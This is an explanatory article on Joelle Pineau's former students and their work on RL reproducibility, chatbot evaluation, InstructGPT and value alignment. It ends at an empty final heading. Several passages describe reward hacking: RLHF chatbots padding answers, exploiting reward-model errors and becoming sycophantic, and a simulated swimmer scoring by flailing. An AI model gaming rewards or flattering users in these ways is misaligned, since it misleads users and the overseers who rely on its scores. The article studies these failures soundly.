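# Joelle Pineau's graduate students and their later work

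## Who studied with Pineau and where they went

Joelle Pineau, born in Ottawa in 1974, is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. She studied engineering at the University of Waterloo and robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of her research is in reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. She has also worked on robots, health care and dialogue systems, which are programs that hold a conversation. The University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*, a biography for a 2026 honorary degree, credits her with pioneering algorithms for making a series of choices without knowing the full situation. In 2017 she became head of a new Facebook laboratory in Montreal, and she later ran all of Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the research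 group of the company now named Meta. Her own page, *Joelle Pineau's webpage at McGill*, dates her leadership of FAIR from 2017 to 2025. In August 2025 she joined Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses, as chief AI officer, and TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026) still lists her in that post. Her job includes overseeing the company's research laboratory, Cohere Labs, according to HumanX's *Joelle Pineau*, a conference speaker page. She remains a professor at McGill, on part-time leave, and takes no new graduate students.

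Ryan Lowe, Peter Henderson, Koustuv Sinha and Riashat Islam studied with Pineau and have since worked on how people train, test and govern AI systems. Lowe and Sinha wrote their doctoral theses under Pineau. Pineau and her McGill colleague Doina Precup both supervised Islam's doctorate. Henderson earned his master's degree at McGill under David Meger and Pineau, and his doctorate at Stanford University under Dan Jurafsky.

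### Four students and their supervisors

Lowe came to McGill in 2014 with a degree in mathematics and engineering from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. He entered a master's programme that year, which led into a doctorate, and his CV from about 2017, *Ryan Lowe*, lists Pineau as supervisor for both. His thesis, *Learning and evaluating neural network models for human-machine communication* (2020), covers two ways to build a machine that can converse. One is to train it on large collections of human dialogue, and the other is to give several programs a shared task and let them learn to signal to one another through reinforcement learning.

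Lowe's thesis opens with a chapter-by-chapter account of who did what, including Pineau's part in the work. She gave technical direction on the dialogue chapters and helped write them, and she guided the later work on how to measure whether programs are really communicating. The account doesn't mention her for the chapter on MADDPG, a method for training several agents at once. In MADDPG, a "critic" that can see all the agents helps each one learn. That work came from Lowe's collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, where he interned in 2017, and he credits the method's central idea to one of them, Igor Mordatch.

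Lowe's turn towards AI safety also seems to have come mostly from outside the laboratory. In the acknowledgements he thanks David Krueger, Jan Leike and the Center for Applied Rationality, among others, for having "slowly nudged me towards working on AI safety". By the time he wrote his homepage, *Ryan Lowe*, he was working with OpenAI's safety team while still Pineau's doctoral student. He later helped write the paper on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained partly on human judgements of its answers.

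Sinha writes in *Koustuv Sinha* that Derek Ruths and Pineau advised his master's at McGill, which he finished in 2018, and that Pineau advised his doctorate there. McLing's *MCQLL meeting*, a notice for a talk he gave in his third year, lists Will Hamilton as a second supervisor. But in *PhD Thesis*, the page about his defence on 2 November 2022, Sinha names only Pineau as his supervisor and thanks Hamilton as a mentor and collaborator. Hamilton's role was probably informal by then, or had ended.

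Sinha's thesis was about systematicity, roughly the ability to apply a learned rule to new combinations of familiar pieces. He and his co-authors first built CLUTRR, a test in which a model reads a short story about a family and has to infer how two of its members are related. Most of the major models they tried failed when the answer took more steps than the training examples did. They then shuffled the words in sentences and found that trained models often did as well as before, and better on some shufflings. Models trained on shuffled text from the start also did well on later language tasks. Sinha took this as a sign that the models relied more on which words occur near each other than on sentence structure. The results concern models from 2019 to 2022, and current models would need new tests. Pineau co-authored all four papers behind the thesis and was more closely involved in it than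 in Lowe's.

After his doctorate, Sinha became a research scientist at FAIR, where he had been an intern, so he stayed in Pineau's organisation after leaving McGill. Meta AI's *Koustuv Sinha* gives his location as New York and lists papers up to October 2025. The recent ones are mostly about whether models that process video can capture how physical objects behave. He is also the lead organiser of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Pineau launched the challenge in 2018, and it became an official track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

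Islam began his doctorate with more RL experience than most students. John Shawe-Taylor and David Silver mentored him as an undergraduate at University College London, and Zoubin Ghahramani advised his MPhil at Cambridge. According to Microsoft's *Riashat Islam*, Precup and Pineau supervised his doctorate at Mila. Both suited a student of RL. In a survey of their McGill laboratory, *McGill Reasoning & Learning Lab*, Lowe (2016) lists RL first among each professor's interests, and lists dialogue and robotics only under Pineau. Islam is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research AI Frontiers, where he works on RL for large AI models.

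Henderson spent the least time with Pineau. In *Peter Henderson*, a biography from his years at Stanford, he describes doing a master's at McGill with Meger and Pineau, working at Amazon as a software engineer and applied scientist, and then entering a joint programme in law and computer science with Jurafsky as his adviser. He finished both Stanford degrees in 2023. Princeton University's *Peter Henderson* lists him as an assistant professor in computer science and in the School of Public and International Affairs, whose research combines machine learning with law and policy.

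The four overlapped in Montreal, and Lowe and Sinha wrote a 2020 paper with Pineau on scoring chatbot conversations automatically. In his thesis acknowledgements, Sinha thanks Lowe as a collaborator, Islam as a friend from the lab and Henderson as a friend from his master's years.

### Other former students

The posts below are the ones people held when the laboratory last updated the student list on McGill University's *Joelle Pineau* page. The list is old. Its newest graduates finished in 2022, and the page still gives Pineau's job as co-managing director of Facebook AI Research. Some of the former students will have changed jobs since then, and those listed as doctoral students may have graduated.

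| Name | Degree at McGill | Post on the laboratory's list |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Bengio | PhD, 2022 | Senior machine-learning scientist, Recursion (drug discovery) |
| Amy Zhang | PhD, 2021 | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Austin |
| Joshua Romoff | PhD, 2021 | Research scientist, Ubisoft (video games) |
| Eric Crawford | PhD, 2021 | None given |
| Martin Gerdzhev | PhD, 2020 | Software engineer, Woven Planet (vehicle software) |
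| Anthony G.X. Chen | MSc, 2021 | Doctoral student, New York University |
| Deepak Sharma | MSc, 2020 | Research scientist, Microsoft |
| Nicolas Angelard-Gontier | MSc, 2018 | Doctoral student, Mila and Polytechnique Montréal |
| Lucas Pagé-Caccia | PhD, in progress | Doctoral student, McGill |
| Harsh Satija | PhD, in progress | Doctoral student, McGill |
| Prasanna Parthasarathi | PhD, in progress | Doctoral student, McGill |
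| Devendra Singh Sachan | PhD, in progress | Doctoral student, McGill |

Including Sinha, the list has six completed doctorates. Four of the graduates went to companies and one, Zhang, went to a university post. The sample is small, and it is incomplete because it omits Lowe, Islam and Henderson.

Pineau's list also omits students from earlier years. Stéphane Ross writes in *Stephane Ross* that he finished a master's under her in 2008 on robots that learn and plan at the same time under uncertainty. Precup's list, McGill University's *Current Students*, adds several people she and Pineau supervised together, including the doctoral student Cosmin Paduraru, the master's student Robin Jaulmes, and the postdoctoral fellows André Barreto and Borja Balle. It also omits Islam. Neither list is complete, so a reader who wants a full roster of Pineau's students has to piece it together from theses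 and personal pages.

### Rewards, ratings and alignment

In RL a system repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It tries to find the way of acting that brings the highest total over time. Researchers usually count later rewards for less, so the total becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. A low γ makes learning easier but can leave the system short-sighted. Pineau and colleagues looked for a way around that trade-off in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, one of the papers on Mila's *Joelle Pineau* page.

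In much of Pineau's work, the system also has only partial information about its situation. For example, a robotic wheelchair with noisy sensors cannot determine with certainty which corridor it is in. One standard approach is to assign a probability to each place the wheelchair might be, update those probabilities with every sensor reading, and choose movements that work well on average given those probabilities.

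The wheelchair's reward can come from something measurable, such as reaching the right door, but nobody has a formula for a good chatbot reply, so researchers usually rely on human ratings instead. Suppose a user writes that a laptop cannot find the wireless network, and the chatbot asks whether the wireless switch is on. A person rates the reply 4 out of 5. A second model, given the same exchange, predicts 2, for a squared error of (4 − 2)² = 4. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that it predicts, say, 2.3, which reduces the error to 2.89. After training on thousands of rated replies, the model can predict fairly well what score a person would give an unrated reply.

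Researchers can use such a predictor to compare chatbots. Lowe built one for that purpose during his doctorate, called ADEM, which learned from human judgements of replies on Twitter. Developers can also use the predicted ratings as rewards. A predictor used this way is called a *reward model*, and it has learned from human judgements to predict how people would rate an output.

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company might take a language model trained on a vast amount of text and train it a little more on ten thousand good helpdesk conversations. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses RL to train the model to score well with a reward model. In the laptop example, the chatbot might generate two replies. The reward model gives 4.1 to the question about the switch and 1.2 to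 a bare "I don't know", without a person having to read either one, and training makes replies like the first more likely. Because the chatbot is trained to get high scores, it also picks up the reward model's mistakes. If raters tended to give long answers high marks whether or not they were correct, the chatbot would learn to pad its answers.

*Alignment* means making an AI system act in line with what its users, its makers or society intend or value, and these groups can disagree. A user may ask for a stranger's home address when the company and most other people would rather the chatbot withheld it. RLHF by itself does not settle whose wishes should take priority. It brings the chatbot closer to the preferences of its raters, who work under the company's instructions.

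Developers can also write down what they want in an *AI constitution*, a set of principles that they use to train or guide a model's behaviour. One principle might be that the chatbot should admit ignorance rather than guess. The bare "I don't know" that received a score of 1.2 from the reward model would then deserve a higher one, at least when the chatbot really didn't know what was wrong with the laptop.

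## Henderson, Islam and Sinha on whether results can be reproduced

A researcher who proposes a new RL method usually compares it with older ones on a simulated task and reports which earned more reward. In 2017 Henderson and Islam, both then at McGill, showed how easily such a comparison can go wrong. They wrote their first paper on the problem for a workshop, with Maziar Gomrokchi and Precup. Islam did his part while an intern at Maluuba, a Microsoft company. A month later they posted a longer version, written with Pineau, Precup, Meger and Philip Bachman, which the AAAI conference published in 2018. Both papers are about reproducibility, or whether others can obtain a study's result again from its description, code and data.

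### Ten runs of one method

An RL experiment uses random numbers to set the neural network's starting values and to make the system try actions it would not otherwise choose. A formula generates these numbers from a single number, the *random seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. With a different seed, a simulated robot makes different early movements, learns from different falls and may end up with a very different score.

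Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested how much the random seed matters in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They tuned TRPO, a popular method that limits how far each update can change the system's behaviour, on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal earns reward for running. Then they ran TRPO ten times, changing only the seed, divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods.

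They checked the difference with a t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the gap that chance would typically produce:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation within a group, a measure of spread, and n is the number of runs. If one group of five runs averaged 4,000 and the other 3,000, each with a standard deviation of 500, t would be 1,000/316, or about 3.2, which most researchers would call significant. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed when there is no real difference. There was no real difference between the two HalfCheetah groups, yet t was −9.0916, with a p-value of 0.0016.

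*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives exactly the same two figures, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same ten runs and should count as one experiment. The figures are averages of tests made throughout training, which makes them hard to compare with an ordinary t-test. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the same procedure gave t = 2.2243 and p = 0.1825, which is not significant.

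Five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a follow-up on choosing the number of seeds, points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer, and so did their own. Some researchers averaged only their best few runs. Islam and colleagues found a routine in a public code library that searched for the best seed.

### Network size, reward scale and code

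Henderson and colleagues then varied other details that papers often left out. The table gives some of their results, each an average of five runs. PPO and DDPG are two other common RL methods, and the network is the one that chooses the system's actions.

| Method and task | What they varied | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on Hopper | Small network, then large | 2,790, then 61 |
| PPO on HalfCheetah | Small network, then large | 2,201, then −1,180 |
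| DDPG on HalfCheetah | Small network, then large | 4,198, then 5,579 |
| TRPO on HalfCheetah | Three public versions of the code | 1,939, 834 and 205 |
| TRPO on Hopper | Three public versions of the code | 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 |

The small network had two layers of 64 units, and the large one had layers of 400 and 300. Even giving every method the same large network would have made PPO look useless and DDPG look excellent. The choice of code matters just as much. On HalfCheetah, one implementation of TRPO scored 1,939 and another only 205, so whether a new method looks like an improvement can depend on which one it is compared with.

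*Reward scaling* means multiplying every reward by a constant. A positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it changes the size of the numbers the network must learn to predict. Earlier papers had recommended a scale of 0.1 for DDPG. Islam and colleagues got much higher rewards on HalfCheetah with no scaling. Henderson and colleagues found that the effect varied from task to task, and in one HalfCheetah test DDPG failed to learn when the scale fell below 0.01.

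A simulated creature could also earn a respectable score without learning its task. In Swimmer, it could earn about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. Henderson and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to show the learned behaviour as well as the reward.

Their main advice was to report every setting and implementation detail, for the older methods as well as the new one. They also said researchers should first check that their copy of an older method performs as well as its inventors reported, then run everything many times with different seeds and test whether the differences are significant. They suggested using a power analysis, rather than a fixed number, to decide how many runs are enough. In this analysis, a researcher artificially raises one set of scores by, say, 25% and counts how often a statistical test detects the change. If it seldom does, the experiment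 needs more runs. Islam and colleagues had asked for more than five runs.

Random seeds still affect results in newer work. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for running RL on the Gazebo robot simulator, tests PPO on a hovering task five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. The learning curves coincided when the seed was the same and spread widely when it changed. The test covers only one task, but it illustrates that fixing the seed lets someone else repeat a run exactly without showing whether the method would work with another seed.

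The same concern applies to language models, since developers have often used PPO for RLHF. A model trained this way also depends on its seed, and measuring how much requires repeating the training with each new seed. This makes Islam's earlier advice expensive to follow in his current field, RL for large AI models.

### The NeurIPS programme

Pineau and Sinha addressed the problem across machine learning. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The programme combined a checklist for authors, a policy on sharing code and a new round of Pineau's reproducibility challenge, this time on papers accepted by NeurIPS.

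Some evidence suggested that better reporting would help. Pineau and colleagues cite the researcher Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably exaggerates the value of the details missing from the papers.

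Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. It asked, for instance, whether they had described the model clearly and given error bars, which show how much a result varies. They could answer yes, no or not applicable. In 87% of submissions the authors said they had clearly defined their measures, but in 36% they said error bars did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of those 36% must have contained experiments. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful.

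Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm to provide code by the final-version deadline. The share of papers with code at that deadline rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Some code was available earlier, in time for review. Reviewers reported having code available in 5,298 cases, looking at it in 2,255 and finding it useful in 1,315.

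For the challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many were students doing a course project. They could consult the original authors, and the journal *ReScience* published a selection of their reports. Pineau and colleagues gave no overall pass rate because they thought most reports were too detailed to reduce to a score. The volunteers had also picked their own papers, so a pass rate would have been a poor guide to the other accepted papers.

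None of this could show that the programme had made research better, and Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on quality. NeurIPS brought in all three measures for everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Code sharing was also common at ICML, another large conference with its own policy, where 67% of papers had code in 2019. Reviewers gave higher scores to papers that came with code, but careful authors may both share their code and write better papers.

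### Code sharing and the challenge since 2019

Later data make the checklist look less important. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that offered code rose from 13% to 69%. But at NeurIPS, the share rose by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 afterwards. The researchers tracked seven kinds of information at each conference, and progress sped up in only 15 of the 35 cases after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline, which could easily be due to chance. The clear exception was information about computer hardware, where the yearly gain at NeurIPS went from 0.81 points to 11.74.

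This comparison measures only the pace of improvement, so it would not detect a one-time jump in code sharing caused by the 2019 programme if the later pace stayed the same.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the period. In 2024, 64% of experimental papers had open code and data, and another 27% had open data only. An earlier study had managed to reproduce 86% of papers of the first kind and 33% of the second, which gives

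0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The estimate is very rough because those success rates come from small samples (6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15), and nobody re-ran the experiments in the thousands of papers it covers.

Code sharing may now be declining. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, including NeurIPS. They also warn that published code does not always do what the paper describes. They propose that authors submit their experiment logs and raw outputs so that reviewers can recalculate the scores. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short example took about five minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour.

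NeurIPS has kept the reproducibility checklist in a different form. NeurIPS (2021) drew on it, in places word for word, for a broader checklist that also covers ethics. NeurIPS (2026) makes that checklist compulsory but still only encourages authors to submit code. The template reprinted in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on email agents, warns that organisers will reject a paper without the checklist, although answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who invented their results could fill in the form as easily as anyone else.

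The challenge has changed more, becoming a place to publish research on reproducibility under Sinha and his fellow organisers. According to NeurIPS, it held its first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025. Its 2026 papers are due to appear at NeurIPS in Sydney between 6 and 13 December. The organisers welcome failed reproductions as much as successful ones, and want studies that test a claim in new settings as well as straight repeats. NeurIPS calls the new track an experiment in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. A paper must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it remains a journal paper that its authors present at the conference.

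### Training on shuffled sentences

Repeating an experiment can confirm a score without showing what the score measures. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied that problem in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, which became part of Sinha's thesis. They asked whether language models did well on standard tests because they had learned grammar. If so, a model whose main training used only text with shuffled words should do badly.

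They used RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. They trained one version on ordinary text from books and Wikipedia. For another, they shuffled every sentence so that no word stayed in its original place, and for others they kept short runs of words together. For a control version, they drew words at random according to how common they are, so the model could not learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence. They trained three copies of each version with different seeds, and each copy took up to 72 hours on 64 graphics processors.

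The researchers then fine-tuned the models on normal sentences for each test. In one test in the table below, the model judges whether a passage answers a question, and in another, whether two sentences mean the same thing. The paraphrase test includes pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The researchers did no fine-tuning for verb agreement. The model had to prefer the correct singular or plural verb, so guessing would score 50%.

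| Text used in the main training | Question answering, % | Paraphrases, % | Verb agreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, with runs of four words kept | 91.7 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Fully shuffled | 89.1 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 66.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |

On the tests scored by accuracy, full shuffling lowered the score by only 3.3 points on average, while training on random words lowered it by 18. Information about which words occur together was evidently enough for most of the score. The models could also learn some word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tests but hardly changed on two.

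The verb results show that shuffling did damage the models' grammar and that the usual tests had mostly failed to detect it. Probes, another common way of looking for grammar, did little better. A probe is a small program trained to recover a sentence's structure from a model's internal numbers. On one set of sentences, probes scored 80.4 with the normal model, 69.3 with the fully shuffled one and 74.2 with the one trained on random words. Random words have no sentence structure to learn, so much of that last score must come from the probe itself. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the field needed harder tests, though they allowed that many language tasks may not require humanlike grammar.

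The next year, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues narrowed the finding in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022). They noticed that Sinha's team had shuffled the text before splitting rarer words into pieces, as RoBERTa requires. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together and in order, which gave the models a clue about what it means for one item to follow another. Using the shuffled model's internal numbers for a normal sentence, a simple classifier picked the earlier of two words about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for one with no information about position.

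Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tests. The fully shuffled model lost less than two points on average on two of them, much as Sinha had found, but it lost 8.1 points on a group that depends more on context. For one kind of question in that group, the model has to work out who "he" is in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit equally well with the other words, so the model needs word order to tell who was explaining to whom.

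## Ryan Lowe, from scoring chatbots to modelling human values

Sinha used shuffled sentences to show that a language model could do well on a test without much of the skill researchers thought it measured. Lowe had already found a similar problem at McGill, where he and his fellow students showed that the usual scores for chatbot replies were only weakly related to how good people thought the replies were. He has spent much of his career since looking for something better to measure.

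### Counting shared words

In the mid-2010s, researchers often tested a chatbot by giving it part of a real conversation, letting it write the next line and comparing that line with what the person had written. They borrowed the comparison from machine translation, where a standard measure, BLEU, counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share. Two good translations of the same sentence usually share many of these.

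Two good replies may share no words. In an example from Lowe's thesis, someone asks a friend what he wants to do that evening, and the friend suggests a movie. The real answer was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot that answered "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" would have made sense but received a BLEU score of 0.

Lowe led a 2016 study of the problem with Chia-Wei Liu, Iulian Serban and Michael Noseworthy, with guidance from Pineau and Laurent Charlin. They asked each of 25 volunteers from the computer science department to rate 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from chats where people help one another with the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with everyone else's. Some replies were random lines, some came from chatbots and some from a person. The table gives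 the correlation between each measure and the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. METEOR and ROUGE are other word-matching measures.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half of the human raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

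On the Ubuntu chats, the team could not distinguish any of the automatic scores from chance. That included measures that compare the meanings of words, even though these had seemed to separate strong chatbots from weak ones.

### ADEM and its failure on new data

Lowe's next project, ADEM, was a program that learned to predict the ratings. It takes three inputs: the conversation so far, a reply that a person really gave, and the chatbot's reply. A neural network that the team had already trained to continue conversations turns each input into a list of numbers, written c, r and r̂. ADEM then calculates

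score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

The first term measures how well the chatbot's reply fits the conversation, and the second how closely it resembles the human reply. M and N are grids of numbers that ADEM learns, while α and β are constants that bring ADEM's initial predictions into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts M and N to reduce the sum of (score − human rating)² over all the rated replies, plus a penalty for large numbers in the grids. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so ADEM tended to predict scores near the average.

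Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The team kept 616 of those replies for the final test, where ADEM's scores had a correlation of about 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for the two-word version of BLEU.

The team's other tests had already shown a sign of trouble. The replies came from three programs and from people, and the team left each source out of the training data in turn, then tested ADEM on it. The correlation averaged only about 0.15, and for one program it was 0.03. Some drop was likely anyway, since replies from a single source vary less in quality than a mixture.

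Lowe later criticised ADEM severely in his thesis, writing that it performed poorly on other data, including in a check by an outside researcher, and that hardly anyone used it. His team had tried it on the ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation. They had expected that for Ubuntu but not for Twitter, and they left the result out of the ADEM paper. Lowe writes that the result "should have been a red flag" and that readers should have known about it.

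Lowe blamed the evaluator's shortcomings on its data. About 4,000 rated replies were too few, and the human-written ones were too short because the workers earned nothing extra for writing more. He thought a better version would need at least tens of thousands of replies, and regular retraining because developers would gradually tune their chatbots to produce what the evaluator scored highly. He also suggested asking people which of two replies was better, instead of asking for a mark out of five. Raters often give good marks to vague replies that would fit almost any conversation, and a direct comparison lets researchers tell them to prefer the more specific one.

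On his homepage, Lowe advised against using ADEM to evaluate chatbots. He was also working on Retrospectives, a project that encouraged researchers to discuss the weaknesses of their past papers openly. It held a workshop at NeurIPS in 2019, the year the conference introduced its reproducibility programme. A checklist can easily miss an unfavourable test that researchers never mention, but they can still disclose it later in a retrospective.

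### InstructGPT

At OpenAI, Lowe worked on a much larger system that learned from human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and lists Lowe and Jan Leike as the team leads. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, so it might answer a question or continue with something the user didn't want.

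The team hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and from customers of OpenAI's language models, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. In the third step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The team also penalised the language model for moving too far from the version fine-tuned on the contractors' answers, to make it less likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

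The reward model learned from pairs. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and in each pair there is a preferred answer, y_w, and a less preferred one, y_l. If x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would choose y_w. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would push the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. Because the loss depends only on the gap, nobody has to decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs for a prompt.

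This is close to what Lowe had wanted for ADEM, with paired choices and far more data. The team could repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons as the language model changed, although most of the comparisons used answers from models that had been through only the first step. The method came from earlier work on summarising text, so ADEM was probably not its source. The reward model's task was also harder than ADEM's, because it had to score answers to new prompts without a human reply as a guide.

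Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time, or 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of what to do. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

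Most of the raters were the contractors whose preferences had been used to train the model, so they were partly judging a system trained to match their own preferences. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same agencies, so this was far from a test on the public. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

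The results are now mainly of historical interest, but training on preferences is still standard. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) says that developers of most widely used AI systems assume a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values. Some developers get AI models to supply the judgements, and some use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preferences without a separate reward model.

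Current models are also prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper counts this as a kind of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. RLHF could encourage sycophancy, as it can encourage padding, if raters like answers that agree with them. The paper relies on other people's studies here and does not estimate how much of the sycophancy comes from RLHF.

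### Value cards and the moral graph

While still at OpenAI, Lowe did most of his work on a project with the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit organisation, on what AI systems should be aligned with. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to replace preferences and slogans with something closer to people's reasons. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are more than a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open for purely practical reasons, but wanting a place where they can talk intimately reflects a value.

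They tested the idea on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. It asked for personal stories and role models until it could write a *value card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

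One participant first said that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After talking about a time when she had thought she was pregnant, she ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users make decisions that fit their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, since she thought it wrong to encourage anyone to follow another religion. The card contains no such limit, so it is a more tolerant version of her view and arguably a different view.

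To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who had moved from one value to another. In one, a parent learns to focus on igniting the child's curiosity instead of instilling discipline. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result was a *moral graph* with 85 values and 100 arrows.

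They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D benefits from both judgements. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" came up most often among people who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as the researchers counted more participants' judgements, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues hope this means the process can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, but the result covers only one value on one question.

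The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show half the participants a story in which the same parent moves from curiosity to discipline.

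The paper's summary gives two figures of about 89%. The first is the 89.1% of participants who felt well represented, which seems to come from a post-trial survey that counted 4 or 5 out of 5 as agreement. The second is the 89% who said their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. But in an appendix, the researchers describe the second figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Someone can accept a result as fair without preferring the winner, so it is safer to read the figure as a judgement of fairness.

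Participants were also judging only the process, since none of them had used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike. Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work. They suggest finding the top-ranked card for each situation, having people or an AI model rate answers by how well they follow it, and then training the model with standard methods such as RLHF. They argue that this would make reward hacking less likely, because the cards are closer to what people care about and each applies only in certain situations. But a person or model would still have to judge the answers, and the model being trained could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

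### The case for thick models of value

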